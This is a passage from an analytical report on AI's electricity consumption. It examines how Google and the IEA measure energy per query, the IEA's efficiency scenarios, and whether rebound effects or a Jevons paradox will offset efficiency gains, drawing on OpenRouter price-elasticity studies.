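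Google's way of calculating the median could make the fall look larger than the change in total electricity use. The researchers calculate the average energy per request for each model, rank the models from lowest to highest, and take as the median the average for the model that handles the middle request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model uses 0.2 Wh per request and a large one uses 4 Wh. If the small model's share of requests rises from 45% to 55%, the median falls 20-fold, from 4 Wh to 0.2 Wh, but average energy per request falls by only 17%.

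Google chose the median because a few very long requests, or models running on underused machines, can distort the average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical request. But Google has not published the average or the mix of models, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from a change like the one in the example.

Estimates for ChatGPT suggest a slower fall. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that each query used about 2.9 Wh, 8.5 times the figure Altman gave less than two years later. Together, the two figures imply that energy per query fell three- to fourfold a year. Oviedo and colleagues consider the older estimate too high, and if they are right, the fall was smaller. The models also changed, so the comparison does not hold the quality of the answers constant.

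The energy used per task can therefore fall tenfold in a year for simple text requests, and Google's figure shows a larger drop. There is little direct evidence that it falls this fast for all AI tasks over several years.

### Ten billion queries a day

The IEA's 2026 report also estimates how much electricity text requests could use in total. It assumes ten billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches and four times ChatGPT's reported volume in mid-2025. It uses a figure of 1 Wh per query to account for some heavier requests. The total is 10 GWh a day, or about 3.6 TWh a year, which is less than 1% of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025.

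The 1 Wh per request that the IEA calls generous may be too low. In the Microsoft simulation, a billion requests use 1.7 GWh, or 1.7 Wh each, if 10% of them need long answers. This includes networking and spare capacity. Ten billion such requests a day would use about 6.2 TWh a year, which is still only 1.3% of data-centre consumption, so the IEA's conclusion holds.

The gap is also large if the comparison covers only AI. Ritchie points out in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, so the ten billion queries would account for about 2% of that. Using all 155 TWh at 1 Wh per query would take about 425 billion queries a day, or around 50 for every person on Earth. The total comes from server counts, so the gap does not cast doubt on it.

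The IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for other work, which it suggests may include training, images and video, agents, and business uses missing from public figures. Known training runs are too small to account for this capacity. The agency's 2025 report estimated that training all large AI models since 2020 had taken about 1.7 TWh in total, excluding the experiments that companies run before training a final model, which could add a lot. But the IEA states that AI's electricity use has shifted "decisively" from training to inference, the use of trained models.

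Agents and video use far more energy per task, but at the IEA's figures it would still take 8.5 billion agent tasks with reasoning a day, or 3.7 billion six-second videos a day, to use 155 TWh in a year. (These calculations are not the IEA's.) Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social-media feeds, advertising, content moderation and translation. People use these constantly without sending a query to a chatbot.

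In the IEA presentation *Powering the Digital Economy*, Kauf (2026) argued that projected growth in AI's electricity use depends on new uses such as agents. Kauf inferred this from investment and projected consumption, reasoning that companies building this much must expect much heavier use. This is not evidence that people already use agents on that scale.

Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing more information. No company that has released figures for energy per query has shown how it will divide its planned capacity between training, text, video, agents and other services, or explained how energy per query will change as reasoning and agents become common. Google and OpenAI have not disclosed the length of their typical requests or the mix of models behind their figures, and developers keep the size of most commercial models secret.

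The public figures are also ageing. In October 2026, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) still relied on 2025 numbers from Google and OpenAI. Outside researchers are trying to fill the gap with estimates. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, launched in September 2026, draws on more than 2,400 test runs of open models. It estimates each closed model's energy per token from that of the open models that perform most like it. The dashboard compares all models on the same number of tokens, so it does not show how much more electricity a model uses when it writes longer answers.

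## Whether efficiency offsets demand growth or feeds it

In its High Efficiency Case, the IEA estimates that faster efficiency gains would cut data centres' electricity use in 2035 by almost a fifth, assuming that cheaper computing doesn't increase demand for it. Cheaper AI probably leads people to use more of it, which would shrink the saving and could even turn it into an increase, though nobody has shown that efficiency gains raise total electricity consumption.

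### The High Efficiency Case

In this case, data centres use around 800 TWh in 2030, about 15% less than in the Base Case. They use 970 TWh in 2035, which the IEA says is a saving of more than 15%. In the Lift-Off Case, they use 1,720 TWh in 2035, about 45% more than in the Base Case. The Lift-Off figures imply a Base Case of about 1,190 TWh in 2035, and therefore a saving of about 220 TWh, or 18%.

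Lower overhead provides just over a third of the saving. Average PUE falls to 1.13 by 2035, compared with 1.21 in the Base Case. That alone would cut consumption by just under 7%, or about 80 TWh. To save the other 140 TWh, IT equipment would have to do the same work with about an eighth less electricity. The IEA expects this to come from better code and algorithms, more custom chips, and "right-sized" models chosen to match the difficulty of each task. The 2026 report also mentions edge computing, which means running models on or near users' devices. This moves some electricity use out of data centres, though the IEA expects the devices to use little extra.

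The Base Case already assumes continued efficiency gains, so the eighth saved in the High Efficiency Case comes only from gains beyond those. This is why the saving seems small even though the energy for a text request can fall tenfold in a year.

The lower PUE is harder to explain. The IEA attributes the efficiency gains mainly to moving work from enterprise centres to colocation and hyperscale ones, but later in the same chapter it describes that shift as "mostly tapped". Some work could still move, because enterprise centres have just under 20% of server capacity in 2030 in the Base Case. Even if companies moved all computing into hyperscale centres like those of 2024, the average PUE would be 1.14, so reaching 1.13 would also require better cooling in hyperscale centres.

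### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

The IEA keeps service demand, the amount of computing work that users want done, the same in both cases. The 220 TWh is therefore an engineering saving: the electricity that efficiency would save if nobody changed how much they used. The rebound effect is the part of that saving lost to extra use:

$$\text{Rebound} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{engineering saving}}$$

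The table applies the formula to the 2035 figures. The IEA does not make this calculation.

| Rebound | Actual saving in 2035 (TWh) | Data-centre consumption in 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (High Efficiency Case) | 220 | 970 |
| 50% | 110 | 1,080 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,190 |
| 120% | −44 | 1,234 |

A rebound above 100%, where efficiency raises total consumption, is called a Jevons paradox. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who rejected the idea that using coal more economically would reduce consumption. "The very contrary is the truth," he wrote in 1865, in a passage quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024).

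Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, as *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) does. The difference matters because a 50% rebound still leaves half the saving. *Carbon Connect* (2024) cites earlier research that found rebounds of 10% to 40% as technologies became more efficient, but notes that nobody had studied the effect in computing. A rebound in that range would leave 130 to 200 TWh of the 2035 saving.

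### Why better cooling should rebound less than better models

Efficiency affects demand mainly through price. Let $\varepsilon$ be the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Let $\theta$ be the percentage by which the price falls when efficiency improves by 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises use by $\varepsilon \times \theta$ per cent, while each unit of use takes about 1% less electricity. For small gains:

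$$\text{Rebound} \approx \varepsilon \times \theta$$

A Jevons paradox occurs when this product exceeds 1.

By a rough calculation, electricity is only a small part of the cost of providing AI. The IEA puts the capital cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over five years, the midpoint of $45,000 comes to $9,000 a year. A kilowatt used continuously for a year is 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $880 at an assumed price of 10 cents each. Electricity is therefore about 9% of the combined capital and electricity cost.

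Better cooling mostly reduces the electricity bill. Even if operators pass on the whole saving, a 1% gain lowers the price of AI by only about 0.09%. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the rebound is 9%. A model that needs half as much computation per answer also halves the number of chips needed, so the price can fall by almost half, and the rebound at the same elasticity is close to 100%. More efficient chips could lead to a small or large rebound, depending on how much more the manufacturer charges for them.

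Where grid connections are scarce, more of the electricity saved by better cooling can go to running extra servers. A site with a 100 MW connection can power 71 MW of IT equipment at a PUE of 1.4 and 83 MW at 1.2. If the owner adds servers until the connection is full again, the site saves no electricity, whether or not the price of AI falls.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to the Jevons paradox

The IEA first discussed rebound in response to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Its design cut the cost of training and running a model, and many investors wondered whether AI would need less electricity. A week after markets reacted to the release, shares in leading AI chip designers had fallen by 20%, and shares in major energy companies had fallen by about as much.

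In its 2025 report, the IEA cautioned that lower costs could encourage greater use, and that reasoning models need much more computing per answer than other language models. It concluded that cheaper models would probably increase both use and computing per answer, which it called "the rebound effect". It did not estimate the size of this effect.

In its 2026 report, the IEA goes further and writes that efficiency gains are spreading the use of AI by making it cheaper and more capable, "a dynamic known as the Jevons paradox". It concludes that AI's total electricity consumption will rise in the near term despite rapid efficiency gains.

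The IEA adopted the stronger term, "Jevons paradox", without stronger evidence. Wider use is a sign of rebound, but the rebound could be 20%, which would offset only part of the savings, or 120%, which would exceed them. Total consumption can also rise when efficiency saves electricity, if demand is growing quickly for other reasons. To show a Jevons paradox, the IEA would have to estimate what consumption would have been without the efficiency gains, and it has not done so. The High Efficiency Case in its 2026 report still holds service demand fixed, so it excludes rebound.

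### The argument and the data for 2025

The case for a Jevons paradox in AI has three premises:

1. Efficiency gains make AI cheaper.
2. Lower prices lead people to use AI more.
3. People also move to tasks that need far more computing, such as reasoning, video and work by agents.

If the extra use outweighs the saving on each task, efficiency raises total consumption.

AI of a given ability has become cheaper. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. They found that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Efficiency is one cause, but prices also depend on competition and profit margins. Models that anyone can download cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured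 ability.

The IEA reports that major AI providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold over the past year. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two-thirds, which suggests that people did not simply keep the savings from cheaper AI. But better models would have attracted users and revenue even if prices had not changed, so these figures do not show how much of the growth came from lower prices.

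The shift to heavier tasks is plausible but poorly measured. On OpenRouter, the average price paid per token hardly changed during 2025, even though the price of a given level of ability fell sharply, because customers moved to more capable models. But a more capable model does not necessarily use more electricity, so prices do not measure how much heavier the tasks became.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption in AI-focused centres rose by 50%, from about 103 TWh to 155 TWh, accounting for roughly three-quarters of data centres' total growth in electricity use. The number of users tripled, so electricity per user fell by half. If energy per task fell tenfold, as the IEA states, each user's demand for computing must have grown about fivefold,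 through more tasks or heavier ones. This estimate is indirect and rough, because AI-focused centres also train models and run AI for services whose users are not counted.

### Whether efficiency caused the growth

Efficiency and consumption can rise together without one causing the other. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* cites figures showing that data-centre workloads grew by 340% while energy use grew by 20–70%. Efficiency gains increased energy use, a Jevons paradox, only if workloads would have grown by less than 20–70% without them. If workloads would have doubled anyway, the gains reduced electricity use.

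The same test is hard to meet for 2025. If efficiency had not improved and each person had used AI as much as in 2024, electricity use would have grown as fast as the number of users. In fact, electricity use grew by 50% and the number of users by 200%. For efficiency gains to have raised electricity use, the number of users would have had to grow by less than 50% without them. The gains would therefore have to account for more than three-quarters of the new users.

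New abilities could also explain the growth in heavy tasks. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) names new applications and lower costs as separate causes of computing's growing energy use. People may have started using coding agents because the agents became good enough rather than because they became cheap. Defenders of the Jevons argument can reply that the two causes are hard to separate, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and few customers would pay for that at 2023 prices. Efficiency therefore explains part of the growth, but nobody has measured how much.

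Investment, rather than efficiency, could also explain growth in electricity use. *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026) argues from OpenAI's 2025 accounts that current AI use needs little electricity, while the valuations of AI companies imply very large growth. If companies build data centres for customers they hope to have, electricity use depends partly on investors' confidence. The IEA likewise expects the pace of construction to be sensitive to market sentiment. Efficiency could increase this investment by making future profits look larger, but share prices fell after the release of DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that investors at first reacted in the opposite way.

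The shortage of chips also limits how efficiency can affect electricity use in the short run. While buyers take every accelerator and keep it busy, a more efficient model lets the chips answer more requests but doesn't change how much power they draw. The rebound is therefore about 100%, meaning that efficiency saves no electricity. It can't raise consumption either, because there are no extra chips to run.

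This shortage will not last, because strong demand for cheap AI gives manufacturers a reason to build more factories. A Jevons paradox is therefore more likely in the 2030s than before. But if the shortage lasts until 2030, the High Efficiency Case's saving of about 145 TWh that year is doubtful.

### How much demand responds to price

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity using data from OpenRouter, where several companies often sell access to the same downloadable model at different prices. They compared each seller's price with the number of tokens it processed each day. After allowing for differences between models and between sellers, they found that a 1% lower price was associated with 1.11% more use. The figure was only 0.55% when they ignored differences between models, but they consider this estimate biased because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular.

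An elasticity of 1.11 would be just enough for a Jevons paradox if prices fell in proportion to efficiency gains. But this figure overstates the whole market's response, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals, which doesn't add to total use. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore read their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5.

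*State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, a far weaker relationship. It compared different models, so the popularity of expensive, capable ones hides much of the effect of price. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if all models became cheaper.

The estimates can give a rough idea of what might remain of the High Efficiency Case's saving. Suppose that the 80 TWh from lower overhead affects prices only through the electricity bill, and that the 140 TWh from better chips and models lowers prices in full proportion. With an elasticity of 0.5, about 145 TWh of the 220 TWh saving survives. With 1.11, about 55 TWh survives, and all of it comes from lower overhead. Better chips and models would then slightly increase consumption, but the whole package would still save electricity. (This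 illustration is not the IEA's, and it ignores shortages of chips and power.)

Both studies cover developers who pay by the token. Many people use chatbots free or for a monthly fee, so an extra request costs them nothing. Efficiency affects how much they use chatbots through companies' decisions, such as whether to raise usage limits or give free users a better model. Those decisions are hard to infer from daily token prices.

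The long-run response could also be larger. Businesses need time to decide whether to use AI and to build it into their work, so they may barely react to a price cut this week but use much more of it after several years of falling prices. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the huge growth in tokens across the industry.

### Whether AI will follow earlier computing

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that a Jevons paradox in AI is "highly plausible". They were responding to predictions that efficiency would make the carbon footprint of training AI models level off and then shrink. They say the outcome depends on business incentives, government policy and social norms as well as technology. They cite company reports showing that Google's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 48% from 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% from 2020.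 These figures show that efficiency did not stop emissions from growing at either company, but they don't show that it caused the growth.

Luccioni and colleagues also accept that alarming forecasts made during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated how much more efficient data centres would become. But they argue that AI will not necessarily follow the same pattern.

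Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centres' electricity use for decades, is among the best-known critics of forecasts of runaway growth. He co-wrote the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025), which Nvidia funded. It gives three reasons why future growth is uncertain: AI systems are becoming more efficient, demand for AI services is unpredictable, and factories can make only so many chips and servers. Anyone who assumes that efficiency always creates enough new demand to cancel its savings overlooks the last two.

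Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, adds that data centres started from a small base. In an August talk, Koomey showed that only one of four major utility areas in Ohio had seen significant growth in electricity demand in recent years (*My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, 2026). Both points are useful to grid planners, but neither bears on the size of the rebound, because a small or local industry can also have a Jevons paradox.

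Whether efficiency offsets demand growth depends largely on whether people eventually have all the AI they want. A household that lights every room gains little from more lamps, however cheap they become. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that reasoning models have no saturation point, because they can keep improving their answers by using more computing, whereas the supply of human-written text limited earlier models. The IEA makes a similar point about agents, which can run continuously without anyone waiting for a reply.

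Buyers' behaviour on OpenRouter suggests that demand for more capable models has limits, at least for some uses. Developers choose highly capable models for programming but much weaker and cheaper ones for translation. Even near the end of 2025, at least 90% of tokens came from models much less capable than the best available. Customers had evidently found good enough models for many tasks, and further efficiency gains on those tasks are more likely to save electricity.
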